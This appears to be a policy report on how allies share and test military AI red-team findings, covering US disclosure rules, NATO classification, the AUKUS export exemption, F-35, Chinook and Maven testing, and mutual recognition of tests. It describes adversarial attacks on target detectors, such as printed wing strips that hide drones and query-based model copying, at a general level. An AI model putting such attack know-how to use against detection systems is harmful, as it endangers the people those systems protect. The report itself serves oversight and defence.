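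GAO reports that about 7,000 arms sales a year go through this kind of review, in which a foreign disclosure officer looks for a policy or earlier decision that covers the request. The search can take from a few days to a year. One official estimated that over 70% of cases continue existing sales, and officers can approve those themselves. Delays at this stage are rare and usually involve new technology. A weakness in an AI detector would have few precedents, so a request to share it would probably be among the slower cases.

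During actual or imminent hostilities, the head of a major American command may give a participating allied force information up to TOP SECRET if their combined operations require it, and report the disclosure afterwards.

### NATO's rules

NATO has its own classification levels, from NATO RESTRICTED to COSMIC TOP SECRET. Members have agreed not to pass classified information outside the alliance without the consent of whoever supplied it. If the United States shared details of a weakness at NATO SECRET, Germany could receive them, but Australia and Ukraine could not unless Washington agreed. Even inside the alliance, readers need both a clearance and a work-related reason to see the information.

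The American directive makes it harder to tell all 32 members at once. At a meeting with several foreign nations, officials must limit what they disclose to the lowest level common to all of them. If 30 of the 31 other allies could receive SECRET information about a detector and one could receive only CONFIDENTIAL, everyone at the meeting would get the CONFIDENTIAL version. The United States could brief the 30 separately, but would have to arrange those briefings and track who had heard what.

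### An invented report on a drone detector

Suppose a US Army red team attacks a detector that uses a camera and a radar to tell small drones from birds. The detector recognises 188 of 200 ordinary drones, but only 70 of 200 with patterned strips on their wings. Britain and Poland have bought the detector, and Ukraine has received it as aid. Canada uses a different one that its developers built from the same open model. The team's report is classified SECRET and includes a paragraph of intelligence that an enemy is already experimenting with similar strips. This example is invented, and the table shows what would probably happen to the report under the public rules.

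| Part of the report | Five Eyes | All NATO members | Ukraine | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | All four partners, without the intelligence paragraph | A shorter warning | The same warning, or more | The Army's disclosure official; the intelligence agency for its own paragraph |
| Attack method | Yes, if it uses public techniques | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Army officials who clear material for release |
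| Files that reproduce the attack | Britain and perhaps Canada | Poland, separately | Perhaps photographs instead | The Army official up to a country's ceiling; the interdepartmental committee above it |
| Model details | Only with the company's consent | Only with the company's consent | Only with the company's consent | The company, then the Army, and the State Department if the company exports them |
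| Fix | Britain; advice for the others | Poland; advice for the others | Yes | The Army, and the State Department if the company exports it |

Sharing the summary does the most good for the least risk. A British battery commander could learn from it to put a person on watch and not rely on the detector alone. To release it, the Army would have to cut the intelligence paragraph or ask the agency that supplied it, and the agency might refuse in order to protect a source. If the red team had copied the strips from a drone that Ukraine captured and described in confidence, the Army would also need Ukraine's written consent before warning Britain.

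The attack method may not be secret. Woo and Lee have already published a way to design patterns against aerial detectors, so a red team that used a similar procedure would reveal little by describing it. The number of attempts and the strength of the attack on the tested detector would still be sensitive.

The files are much harder to release, because an enemy could print the strips from them the same day. The fifth criterion requires a purpose for each recipient. Britain needs to check its own detectors. Canada could argue that it should test whether the attack transfers to its model. It could also offer its results in return, which would help with the fourth criterion. New Zealand has no related detector, so it would have trouble showing a purpose. The files might therefore carry "REL TO USA, CAN, GBR", and Poland would need its own decision.

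Ukraine has the most urgent need but also the greatest risk of losing a computer to the enemy. The shortcut for commanders would not help, because American forces are not fighting alongside Ukraine's. The Army could send photographs of the strips, which would let crews recognise them without giving away the print files or test recordings.

Who may see model details depends first on the company. The directive forbids officials to release trade secrets without the owner's consent unless a law authorises it. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) reports that most defence contracts leave the data rights with the contractor. Companies have commercial reasons to keep weaknesses quiet, and a government has little bargaining power once the red team has found something embarrassing, so a government that wants to share weaknesses should settle the matter in the contract.

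The fix would go mainly to countries that own the detector. After a sale or gift, American officials may disclose what the owner needs to operate and maintain the equipment. Before that, they must withhold specific information on its vulnerability to countermeasures. So a country still considering the detector could sign the contract without learning about the strips, although it would have the strongest reason to ask. Sending the fix also reveals something about the flaw, because an enemy who obtained the old and new versions could run both on thousands of altered pictures and look for those that gave different results.

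### What the AUKUS exemption eases

Export law is a separate obstacle. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), Americans generally need approval from the State Department to export military equipment, technical data about it, or help in using it. An engineer at the detector's manufacturer who explained the unpublished weakness to a British colleague by phone would probably be exporting technical data, even if nothing she said was classified.

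Since September 2024 Australia, Britain and the United States have had an exemption. Under eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, as it stood in June 2026, a transfer needs no licence if it meets these main conditions:

- it stays within the three countries;
- both sides are national government bodies, registered American exporters or approved British or Australian organisations, called Authorized Users;
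- the item is not on a list of excluded technologies;
- the value is below the level at which Congress must be notified.

According to the Department of State's final rule of December 2025, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, more than 700 organisations in Australia and Britain had become Authorized Users. In a three-month check, the excluded list ruled out about 18% of the licence requests for the two countries, which the Department processed in 16.6 days on average. For routine, unclassified work, such as a British firm testing an American company's software, the exemption removes a real delay. *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade* reports that the Commerce Department has also dropped licence requirements for many technologies with both civilian and military uses going to Australia or Britain.

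A red-team report may still be on the excluded list. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, an unofficial copy, lists certain classified equipment for countermeasures and "counter-countermeasures", along with classified technical data directly related to that equipment. A counter-countermeasure keeps a sensor working when an enemy tries to deceive it. Data on how strips fool the detector's radar might qualify, depending on how the State Department categorises the detector. Australia and Britain keep their own excluded lists, and the three lists do not match exactly.

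The State Department has confirmed that classified transfers can use the exemption, but it removes only the need for an export licence. The regulation leaves other American security requirements in force, and the Department of Defense still has to decide whether Britain may have the information. A contractor with a SECRET report on its own detector could meet every condition of the exemption and still commit a serious offence by sending the report to an Authorized User without that decision.

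The exemption does not extend to the rest of the Five Eyes and NATO. The State Department declined commenters' requests to add Canada and to let Australia and Britain approve onward transfers of unclassified items to NATO and Five Eyes partners. Canada has its own older exemption and, like Australia and Britain, gets faster licence decisions. The final rule added some freedom outside the three AUKUS countries, but only for contractors supporting those countries' armed forces. For example, a British contractor working alongside British troops in Estonia could bring in American equipment that the United States had already licensed for export, as long as it was not on the same excluded list.

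### The case for withholding

An enemy who got the files could use the strips without further development and put them on every drone within a week. Developers may take months to retrain the detector, and each copy has the flaw until its owner installs the new version.

More readers also mean more chances of a leak. If each reader independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the report in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 0.5% with 50 readers and about 18% with 2,000. A report that went to every air-defence unit in the alliance would have far more than 50 readers.

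Another reason to withhold the finding is that the enemy's system may have the same weakness. If the enemy's developers started from the same open model, similar strips could hide American drones from its detectors. Telling allies would increase the risk that the enemy found out and repaired its system. A government that kept quiet might save its own crews' lives in a later battle, and an official who weighs disclosures by their benefit to the United States has to take that seriously.

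This case is weaker when the report already has many readers. By the same arithmetic, if 2,000 Americans have read it, adding 100 allied engineers raises the risk of a leak from about 18.1% to 18.9%. Halving the American readership would reduce the risk much more than excluding the allied engineers. Leaks also often come from a country's own personnel. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an American airman who had used his work access to post classified documents online, some of them about the war in Ukraine.

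### The case for sharing

An ally that doesn't know about the strips may pass its detector's mistakes to the other allies. If a Polish battery records an attack drone as a bird, the American headquarters that shares its air picture will see a bird too. The United States would be relying on a detector it knew to be faulty, without having told Poland. The Canadian detector may also fail, but nobody in Canada would have a reason to test it with those strips.

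Secrecy also protects an ally only until the enemy finds the weakness independently. Strips are easy to try, and according to the invented report's intelligence paragraph, an enemy is already trying them. An ally that has been warned but has no fix can still add a second sensor or put more people on watch.

One software case supports parts of both arguments. In April 2017 hackers published an attack on Windows that Microsoft said had come from the NSA, which had reportedly kept the flaw secret for years. Within a month, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted hospitals in England. As advocates of withholding would expect, the attack was dangerous once others had it. But secrecy did not prevent the leak, and a close ally's public services suffered. Microsoft had released a fix in March, which protected only those who installed it.

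Evidence on disclosure suggests that some of the delay has little to do with danger. GAO reports that some reviews for Ukraine took weeks instead of the usual year, and the Pentagon counted some that took hours. Officials managed this by working overtime and putting other work aside. Six of ten organisations the Pentagon surveyed had missed review deadlines, some partly for lack of staff, and the Navy alone estimated it was short of 126 people. Some disclosure officers lacked the clearance to learn why a request had stalled, so they could not tell the ally what to change. GAO had already found, in its work on command-and-control experiments, that overly restrictive classification hindered sharing even inside the Pentagon.

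These cases show that sharing was slow or obstructed, but not that officials refused requests they should have approved. State Department officials told GAO that rushing such reviews could be dangerous. But if a review takes a year, developers may have already replaced the model by the time the warning is shared.

On balance, the case for withholding is strong for the files and weak for the summary. An enemy that read a leaked summary would learn to experiment with wing patterns, which it could have thought of without help. With the files, it could skip the experiments. Where the enemy's own detector probably has the same flaw, even the summary deserves more caution, but officials should have to show evidence of the shared flaw and set a date to review the decision. Otherwise they could cite the possibility to withhold almost any finding.

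### Reforms in progress

The Pentagon can approve some releases in advance through its existing "anticipatory policies", which set baseline reviews for a given technology and group of countries before anyone asks. One for AI red-team findings could let the Army send a summary within days to every country that operates the detector and leave the files for individual review. Stanley-Lockman similarly recommends that allies choose beforehand which parts of their test data they are most willing to exchange.

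In a law of 18 December 2025, Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to produce a framework for reform (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1086*, 2025). The framework must include recommendations for updating the National Disclosure Policy for AI, counter-drone and autonomous systems. According to GAO, officials had completed 26 of 33 items by May 2026 in a separate set of reforms that began in November 2025.

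*DoW Finalizes Arms Transfer Realignment* (Saliman, 2026) reports that the Defense Technology Security Administration, the office leading that earlier set, moved in February 2026 from the Pentagon's policy chief to its acquisition chief. The law still makes the policy chief responsible for revising NDP-1, so the two offices will now have to work together across separate chains of command. Congress also ordered a yearly audit of refused export licences, but did not mention red-team findings. The audit would also miss an ally whose licence request was stopped by a disclosure officer.

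## What buyers may test in imported American AI systems

A country that cannot get an American red-team report on a weapon it has bought could run its own adversarial tests. How much it can test depends on what the seller provides and what the buyer is allowed to do with it. Foreign owners of the F-35 fighter can write some of its data, in laboratories on American bases. Britain bought Chinook helicopters and then could not prove that their software was safe. NATO bought the Maven Smart System, an AI platform from the American company Palantir, and has tried it in exercises.

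### What a testing team needs

Suppose Norway buys an American drone that recognises vehicles by itself, and Norwegian scientists want to know whether paint or netting can fool it.

| What they need | What it lets them do | What can stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The drone, for long enough to risk damaging it | Attack its sensors and radio links | Price; sale terms |
| The software version that Norwegian troops will use | Get results that apply in the field | The seller changes the version during the tests |
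| A test interface that accepts pictures and returns the model's answers | Try thousands of altered pictures without flying | The seller has not built one, or keeps it for its own engineers |
| The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Calculate the most damaging change directly | Trade secrets, export licences, anti-tamper devices |
| The training data | Look for poisoned pictures and for gaps, such as a lack of snow | Secret footage, some of it from other countries |

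After the drone itself, the interface to the model is probably the most useful item. A computer could use it to send the model a thousand altered pictures in an afternoon, which is enough for some attacks. Without it, the scientists can only watch what the drone does, and a thousand attempts at ten flights a day would take 100 days. Having the weights makes the search for attacks more thorough, so a test that finds nothing is better evidence that the detector is sound.

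American arms export law requires a foreign buyer to promise not to pass equipment to anyone except its own officials, employees and agents without American consent. Norway would therefore need permission to lend the drone to a British red team. American engineers might also need an export licence, possibly with conditions, to help connect the test equipment.

Manufacturers fit anti-tamper devices to stop anyone who buys or captures a weapon from studying its most sensitive parts. Typical measures are encrypted memory, sensors that detect an opened case, and circuits that erase the software. A team that opened a drone to read its AI model's weights could erase them. These devices do not prevent attacks from outside the case, such as showing the camera a painted truck. Software licences often forbid customers to reverse-engineer a product, and some forbid them to publish measurements of its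 performance.

### The F-35's threat data

The F-35 depends on files called mission data to recognise threats. *Canada raises flag joining international reprogramming lab team*, written by King for the US Air Force, describes them as information that helps the aircraft sense, identify, locate and counter threats in the electromagnetic spectrum. If a file lists an enemy radar as sending 1,000 pulses a second and the enemy retunes it to 1,300, the jet may fail to identify the radar or mistake it for another. Engineers in a laboratory can imitate the new signal, check how the jet's electronics respond, and add the signal to the file.

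The terms for doing this differ among F-35 owners. In October 2014 the programme's director announced a compromise that gave partner nations their own laboratories, according to Studeri's *Eglin getting two new F-35 labs*. SLDinfo's *Software Upgradeability and the F-35 Global Enterprise* (2019) explains that the labs generally correspond to each country's level of access. The American laboratory is at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Australia, Canada and Britain share the laboratory next door, and Norway and Italy share another nearby, according to AviationPros' *United Kingdom, Australia Open F-35 Lab at Eglin AFB* (2020). Customers outside the partnership, at first Japan and Israel, went to a laboratory at Point Mugu in California.

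An official told Janes that the three-nation laboratory develops, verifies and validates mission data so that its members can quickly reprogramme their jets for "sovereign missions". This access is expensive. Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin to add new F-35 Mission Data Load production line at ACURL* reports that Lockheed Martin, which makes the jet, has a contract worth up to $213.3 million to support an upgrade, including a new line for producing and testing the data, by July 2027.

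The partners can therefore test and correct the data but have much less control over the program that uses it. If the jet fails to recognise a retuned radar because its signal is missing from the file, Australia can add it. If the fault is in the way the program combines signals from several sensors, Australia would probably have to report it and wait for an update. The United States governs those updates, according to Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears*. Even the US government lacks some of the rights a tester would want. Losey (2025), in *Allvin*, reports that US Air Force officials regret not getting the data rights to the F-35, and that the lack of them has slowed repairs. The Pentagon cannot easily sell those rights to an ally because it does not own them.

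Israel reportedly got different terms for the F-35. Fakti's *Computer brain! F-35 software can be jailbroken like an iPhone*, a Bulgarian article based on reporting by The War Zone, says Israel is the only country that may install its own software on the jet, operate outside the shared logistics network and do its own heavy maintenance. Soha's *“Mất lòng nhau”... F-35 bị lộ "bí mật chí mạng"*, a Vietnamese article, adds that Israel's software runs on top of the original and that the United States has repeatedly refused to let Israel change the source code. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither quotes the contracts. If they are right, Israel can test how its own additions behave on the jet but cannot examine the American software underneath.

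The "jailbreak" in Fakti's title refers to a claim by Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, who said in February 2026, without giving details, that owners could unlock an F-35 "just like an iPhone". An owner that tried would break its terms of use and could lose spare parts and technical support, according to Soha. It would also be testing a version that no other air force flies. Ken Munro, a security tester quoted in Thubron's *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"*, pointed out that independent researchers cannot buy an F-35, so its weaknesses are unlikely to become public. This makes the owners' own testing more important.

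Mission data is a library that people write, so the F-35 arrangement separates the buyer's part from the seller's fairly cleanly. A neural network is harder to divide. If Norway retrained its drone's detector on pictures of snow-covered trucks, the retraining could change the detector's output for every other vehicle, and somebody would have to test the whole model again.

### Chinook Mk3, a software case

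The best-documented failure to obtain test evidence is a British helicopter purchase. In 1995 Britain ordered 14 Chinooks from Boeing. Six have flown satisfactorily since, according to UK Parliament's *Report on MoD’s Chinook helicopter programme* (2009). The Ministry of Defence had the other eight modified for special forces, with different cockpit electronics. When these Mk3 helicopters arrived in 2001, the ministry could not show that the cockpit software met British airworthiness standards. As a result, it could fly them only in clear weather and above 500 feet, according to Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004).

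Boeing had delivered what the contract specified, but the contract didn't require an analysis of the software to British standards. Army Technology reports that officials had failed to ask for access to the source code when they ordered the helicopters, and that Boeing later refused to provide it, citing its intellectual property. Britain therefore had no way of proving that the software was safe, though this did not mean that it was faulty.

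The ministry spent years on a plan called Fix to Field, then dropped it in 2007 and converted the helicopters to the older Mk2 standard. It estimated the cost of the conversion without consulting Boeing, and the estimate later rose by 70%. According to the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence* (2008), the total cost from first purchase to the end of the conversion would be about £422 million, up from £259 million at delivery. It took until the end of 2010 for all eight to reach the front line. Meanwhile, British troops in Afghanistan made more dangerous journeys by road because they were short of helicopters.

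Edward Leigh, who chaired the parliamentary committee, blamed the "appalling decision" to buy the aircraft without securing the code. The head of the National Audit Office put more weight on slow decisions and unclear requirements. They were probably both right, because the missing code would have mattered less if Britain had kept the standard cockpit. A seller's evidence covers the version it tested, and each change the buyer asks for makes that evidence less applicable.

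A government that remembered the Chinook might insist on the source code of its next AI weapon, but it might still be unable to test the weapon properly. An analyst can follow cockpit code line by line and check what it does with each reading. A neural network's code is often short and ordinary, and the behaviour that matters comes from millions of weights, which no one can read this way. The buyer would also need the weights or a test interface, and a description of the training data.

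### Maven Smart System NATO

NATO completed the purchase of Maven for Allied Command Operations on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The purchase took only six months and involved no competition. A NATO representative told Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine member nations. Operational use is useful evidence, but it mostly shows that the software worked for users who wanted it to succeed.

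NATO then tested the system itself. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) describes extensive testing over the previous year, including during the exercise Steadfast Deterrence. Maven reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026. Four days later, NCIA confirmed in a letter that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. NATO's Security Accreditation Board also approved it for the alliance's classified network.

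None of these steps is the same as attacking the AI. Acceptance tests check a product against a list of requirements, which NATO has not published. Accreditation, as with the companies in DIANA's AI challenge, probably covers ordinary network security but not whether a false report could mislead the AI. In Steadfast Deterrence, the exercise staff used the system partly to play the enemy, automating scripts and the opposing forces' responses. NATO did not mention red-teaming when it announced the milestone, but it may have done some in secret, which would be natural for a classified command system.

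NATO may be able to test parts of Maven without Palantir's help. The platform can run any AI model, and NATO named those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. Both companies have released some models whose weights anyone can download. If NATO uses one of these, its scientists can attack an identical copy in their own laboratory with full knowledge of how it works. Palantir's own software controls which data a model sees and what actions its answers can trigger. Weaknesses in permissions and connections are often more dangerous than those in the model, as the Five Eyes agencies' example of the procurement agent shows. To look for such weaknesses in Palantir's software, NATO would need a full working copy of Maven and a licence that allows attacks on it.

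The flexibility also increases the amount of testing. Janes reports that NATO built and deployed more than 50 applications on Maven during 2025. If each of 50 applications could run on either of two models, testers would have 100 combinations to attack. Testing each one for two days would take 200 working days. A new version of either model would put half the results out of date. NATO would have to start with the applications that could do the most harm.

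Some allies doubt they know enough about Maven. A British vice admiral told Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding" what it could do. AFCEA quotes General Patrick Justel of the French Army asking whether to "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions. France has tested a rival, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise, and the Dutch House of Representatives wants an alternative to Palantir within two years. These objections are mainly about dependence on an American company, but a government that could switch suppliers would also be better placed to demand testing rights.

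### The duty to review new weapons

Many buyers have a legal reason to test. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when they study, develop, acquire or adopt the weapon. Most European customers of the United States have ratified the protocol, as have Australia and Canada. The United States has not, though it set up its own weapons reviews in 1974.

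The article doesn't specify how to carry out a review. In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand 2006), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes the view that a buyer cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's view that a weapon is lawful, or on another state's evaluation. According to the guide, the buyer should obtain all the relevant data before signing the purchase agreement, and its reviewers should have the power to order tests. The guide is not binding, but the article's requirement to "determine" whether a weapon is lawful would mean very little if a buyer could just accept the seller's word.

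A state can still use the seller's data if its own experts can judge them. Suppose the American maker of Norway's drone reports 400 trials in which the drone mistook two civilian vehicles for military ones. That is an error rate of 0.5%, and the maker may have reported it honestly. But if all the trials took place in a desert, Norway could learn little from them about how the drone would perform on a road in January. If Norwegian testers then ran 60 trials in snow without a mistake, they could be 95% confident that the error rate there was below about 5%. A reviewer might find that too high and order more trials, or approve the drone only for areas without civilian traffic. The ICRC's guide allows for conditions of this kind.

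Adversarial testing belongs in such a review when an enemy could turn the weapon on civilians. Lawand's guide lists the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism among the facts to consider. An enemy who found a pattern that made the drone mistake buses for missile launchers could cause an attack that ordinary tests had not predicted. Under the guide, the buyer should get the relevant information before it buys, but American disclosure rules prevent the release of details about a weapon's vulnerabilities until after the sale. The buyer could get around this by running its own tests on a demonstration model before signing.

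The duty also continues after the purchase. The guide calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon or new evidence emerges about its performance. If the seller retrained the detector every month, Norway could therefore have to review the drone twelve times a year. Norway could reasonably run a short set of standard attacks on each version and hold a full review only if the results changed, but it would need to know about every update.

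State practice falls well short of the guide. The ICRC (2016) counted 174 parties to the protocol, but only 15 to 20 were known to conduct their own reviews. Many others relied on information from manufacturers and on reviews by other states. Even when a state does conduct a review, its allies may not learn the result, because members have to share their procedures but don't have to share their conclusions. The guide dates from before most of today's military AI, and The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* mentions that the ICRC was preparing an update.

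### The seller's case and the buyer's

A seller has good reasons to keep control of a detector's weights and how it is tested. Each foreign laboratory that holds the weights is another place an enemy could steal them from, and an enemy who had them could design attacks directly. A test interface reveals less, but someone could use enough queries to train a substitute model, so a seller might want to limit the number of queries.

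Sellers also want every customer to use the same version. If ten countries each had their own detector, and the developer took three weeks to test a repair on each in turn, the last country would wait 30 weeks. The Chinook Mk3 shows the risk of owning a version unlike anyone else's. But a single version gives every owner the same blind spot, and nobody will find it if they all rely on the same American tests.

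The buyer's main argument for testing is that its own ministers answer for the result. In Britain the defence secretary has ultimate responsibility for the airworthiness of military aircraft, according to the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence* (2004). An American certificate does not remove that responsibility. The ministry also told MPs, in the UK government's *Public Accounts Committee Recommendations*, that it often modifies what it buys because Britain does not always see threats as other nations do and uses its equipment differently. That reasoning applies especially to a detector trained mostly on American footage.

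The seller's reasons justify refusing copies of the weights, and often changes to the software. They are much weaker reasons to refuse tests, because Norway can attack a sealed drone without learning its secrets. Handling the results is harder, because any pattern Norwegian scientists found that defeated the drone would also defeat those of every other owner, including the United States. The manufacturer could fairly ask Norway to report such a pattern at once and protect the files as carefully as the Americans would.

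### Four remedies

| Remedy | What the buyer gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow: a third party keeps the code, weights and build tools, and releases them in agreed cases | Access if the seller goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product | Little help with testing before then, and the stored copy may be old |
| Supervised testing: the buyer brings its attacks to the seller's site | Results on the real system | The seller learns which attacks the buyer fears, and controls the conditions |
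| Joint laboratory, as for the F-35 | Regular testing and the power to correct some data | High cost, and a site in the seller's country |
| Contract clauses: rights to a test interface, earlier test reports and notice of updates | Testing at home, on the buyer's own terms | The buyer has to win them before it signs |

A joint laboratory makes sense for a fleet of expensive jets that will fly for decades. Few countries would pay for one to test a small order of drones, though several owners could share a laboratory, as Australia, Canada and Britain do. Supervised testing is cheaper and would suit a model whose weights the seller will never release. The buyer could use only published attacks in these sessions and hold back its most sensitive ones.

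Contract clauses are probably the best choice for most buyers, and the other remedies depend on them, since a seller does not have to open its laboratory or place anything in escrow unless the contract requires it. For the Norwegian drone, the contract could require a sealed copy of the detector with a test interface, a new copy with each update, and a deadline for repairing any serious weakness. The manufacturer could keep the weights encrypted and cap the number of queries.

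A buyer has less leverage after signing a contract, but sometimes it still has some. Two countries threatened to leave the F-35 programme because of its problems, according to Pentagon documents described in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t* (Insinna, 2019). The same threat from a customer for a few dozen drones would carry little weight, but several customers negotiating together might be taken seriously. Another reason to negotiate together is that the contract can settle in advance whether, for example, Norway may tell Denmark about a weakness in a drone that both fly.

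## Accepting an ally's test results

If Norway and Denmark fly the same drone, Denmark will eventually ask whether it has to repeat Norway's tests. Suppose Norway has a range with jammers, painted trucks and a team that knows how to attack a target detector. Denmark could rent the range and bring its own drone and testers, trusting Norway only to run the equipment properly. It could draw its own conclusions from Norway's test data, but then it has to trust that Norway recorded everything, including the attacks that worked. Or it could run no tests and accept Norway's verdict that the drone is good enough, relying on Norway's choice of attacks, pass mark and idea of how soldiers will use the drone.

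In a 2021 study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Stanley-Lockman called testing an "important, but underrepresented" part of military AI cooperation. The study lists joint trials, exercises and simulations among the activities that could help. It also recommends starting with existing agreements, which governments can use sooner than new ones. Allies have tested together more since then, including in trials at Upavon, Jervis Bay and Cultana. They have agreements on sharing ranges, exchanging data and recognising each other's checks, but no public agreement obliges a government to accept another's red-team result on a military AI system.

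### The Pentagon's international test programme

Until 2001, foreign governments generally obtained American test services through the arms sales system. A law that year created the International Test and Evaluation Program, which DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, has run since 2003, according to DOT&E's *International Test and Evaluation Program (ITEP)*. The United States first signs a framework with its partners, and they then add a separate agreement for each test or project. It has 12 frameworks with single countries and two with groups. DOT&E describes one group as the Five Eyes and the other, which dates from January 2021, as the United States, France, Germany, Italy and Britain.

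Two kinds of agreement matter most here. Under "reciprocal use of test facilities", a country pays to use another's range. Under "cooperative test and evaluation", as DOT&E defines it, countries interested in the same system share the planning, data analysis, reporting and cost.

Canada used the first kind to test an armoured personnel vehicle at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland between February 2022 and December 2023. The testers put the vehicle on a tilting table, drove it in circles, and made it change lanes and turn suddenly. They also measured its steering, tyres and suspension vibration. The American site supplied measurements for a Canadian purchase, and Canada still had to decide for itself whether the vehicle was good enough. None of the tests involved attacking the vehicle. A Canadian team could bring a driverless truck to such a range and attack it there, but a separate agreement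 would have to cover the jammers or lasers.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 34 agreements in effect during the year to September 2025, 17 of them new. Some involve testing equipment against attack. An American jet carrying missile simulators has flown against Canadian warships to test their defences, and Britain can have its cameras and optical materials tested against lasers. A Five Eyes working group on cyber security covers coalition missions and joint weapons. None of the 34 descriptions mentions red-teaming an AI model.

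The agreements on robots cover measurement methods. The US Army has lent Germany instruments and software so that German testers can standardise their procedures and data analysis for autonomous vehicles. A working group with Italy exchanges test procedures for unmanned vehicles, including armed ones. This work has to come before the allies accept each other's results, because a German result is of little use to the US Army if the two countries time a robot's reaction to an obstacle differently.

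The agreement that comes closest to accepting an ally's test results covers the F-35. Australia, Britain and the United States test the jet together under an arrangement that runs until October 2033 and is meant to eliminate redundant test costs and provide test reports. A country that receives a report on a jet it also flies may decide not to repeat a flight. But all three took part in the programme, so none relies on a conclusion that another country reached alone.

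An ally that relies on an American verdict should read how the testers reached it. DOT&E reviewed the testing behind 26 system evaluations in that year's reports and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. One reason some testing fell short was that the tested system did not represent the one troops would receive. This problem is common with software, and an ally that saw only the final rating might miss it.

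The quality of the verdict also depends on the testers' resources. Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that the testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against new technologies such as AI. POGO, an American watchdog group, says that the Pentagon later cut DOT&E's staff by more than half and that the number of programmes it oversees fell from 251 to 152. DOT&E counted 173 systems in September 2025. By either count, many systems fall outside its oversight, and for those an ally would have to depend on tests by the service that wants to buy the weapon.

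### Quality inspectors and security certificates

NATO countries already accept each other's work in one narrow area, government quality assurance, under an agreement called *STANAG 4107* (2023). If Denmark buys radios from a Canadian factory, for example, it can ask Canadian officials to inspect production on its behalf. The purpose, according to a since-replaced edition of NATO's *AQAP-2070*, is to provide confidence that a product meets the contract's quality requirements. The officials concentrate on requirements that pose a risk to the buyer or that the buyer's law requires them to check. However, the United States ratified the agreement with reservations, according to *246.406 Foreign governments*, an American purchasing rule.

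A Canadian inspector could confirm that a factory installed the correct version of a detector and kept the test records the contract required. If the contract didn't mention attacks, the inspector would have no reason to ask about them. Denmark could make the inspection more useful by requiring the manufacturer to red-team every new version and save the logs. The inspector could then check that the company had done the work, but not how good its red team was.

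Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, comes closer to red-teaming. A laboratory examines a product such as a firewall or a smart card, a national body issues a certificate, and other members of the Common Criteria arrangement recognise it. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, the arrangement had 33 members by December 2024, some of which accept certificates without issuing any. Members trust one another's certificates because each issuing body has to meet common standards, according to Common Criteria.

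Members normally have to recognise only levels 1 and 2 of the seven-level assurance scale, plus a set of requirements for repairing flaws. At level 2, evaluators look for weaknesses but assume an attacker with only basic skill and equipment. The main exception to the level 2 limit, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, is a certificate based on a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed specification that experts from several countries write for one type of product. A version of the arrangement hosted by Common Criteria, apparently from before a 2014 revision, also lets a member decline a certificate when the product will protect classified information, which would often be the case for military AI.

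These profiles are the most useful idea here for military AI. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* justifies them by the need for comparable and reproducible evaluation results. Allies could write a similar profile for one kind of system, such as software that finds vehicles in drone footage. It would specify the attacks every laboratory has to try, the number of trials and the conditions. A profile for all military AI would be too vague to give comparable results.

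Governments also recognise each other's results from some time-limited tests. France and Germany each certify products by giving evaluators a set amount of time to examine them and try to break their security. In ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the participating agencies undertake to keep these processes consistent and to build trust in each other's "technical judgement and competence". A red-team test of an AI model also ends when time runs out, even if the testers have not tried everything. Two agencies can learn each other's methods through regular discussion, which would be harder among 32 allies.

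| Arrangement | What others can recognise or share | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| International Test and Evaluation Program | Access to ranges, loans of equipment, and data or reports where the partners agree | No general duty to accept a partner's verdict |
| STANAG 4107 | An ally's inspection of whether a product meets the contract's quality requirements | Says nothing about attacks unless the contract does |
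| Common Criteria | A security certificate for a stated version of a computer product | Mostly low levels of assurance; members may make exceptions for classified uses |

### NATO's unfinished certification standard

In February 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO said the standard would be "user-friendly", include quality controls, and help industry and institutions keep their projects in line with international law and the alliance's values. It was due by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023).

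NATO does not appear to have published or announced a finished standard. Its slides from 2024 listed the creation of the board as a milestone but no completed standard. The revised AI strategy of July 2024 still described best practice in testing and certification as something to develop. The strategy also set the goal of an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing AI that would use DIANA's test centres, but a list of available laboratories would not commit one ally to accepting another's results.

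Even a finished standard would probably not certify that a system had survived an attack. In its summary of the board's work, NATO calls it a "process standard", meaning it would check how an organisation develops and manages AI. An assessor might ask whether a team had documented its training data and named the person responsible for the system. A team could do this well and still produce a detector that a printed sheet can fool.

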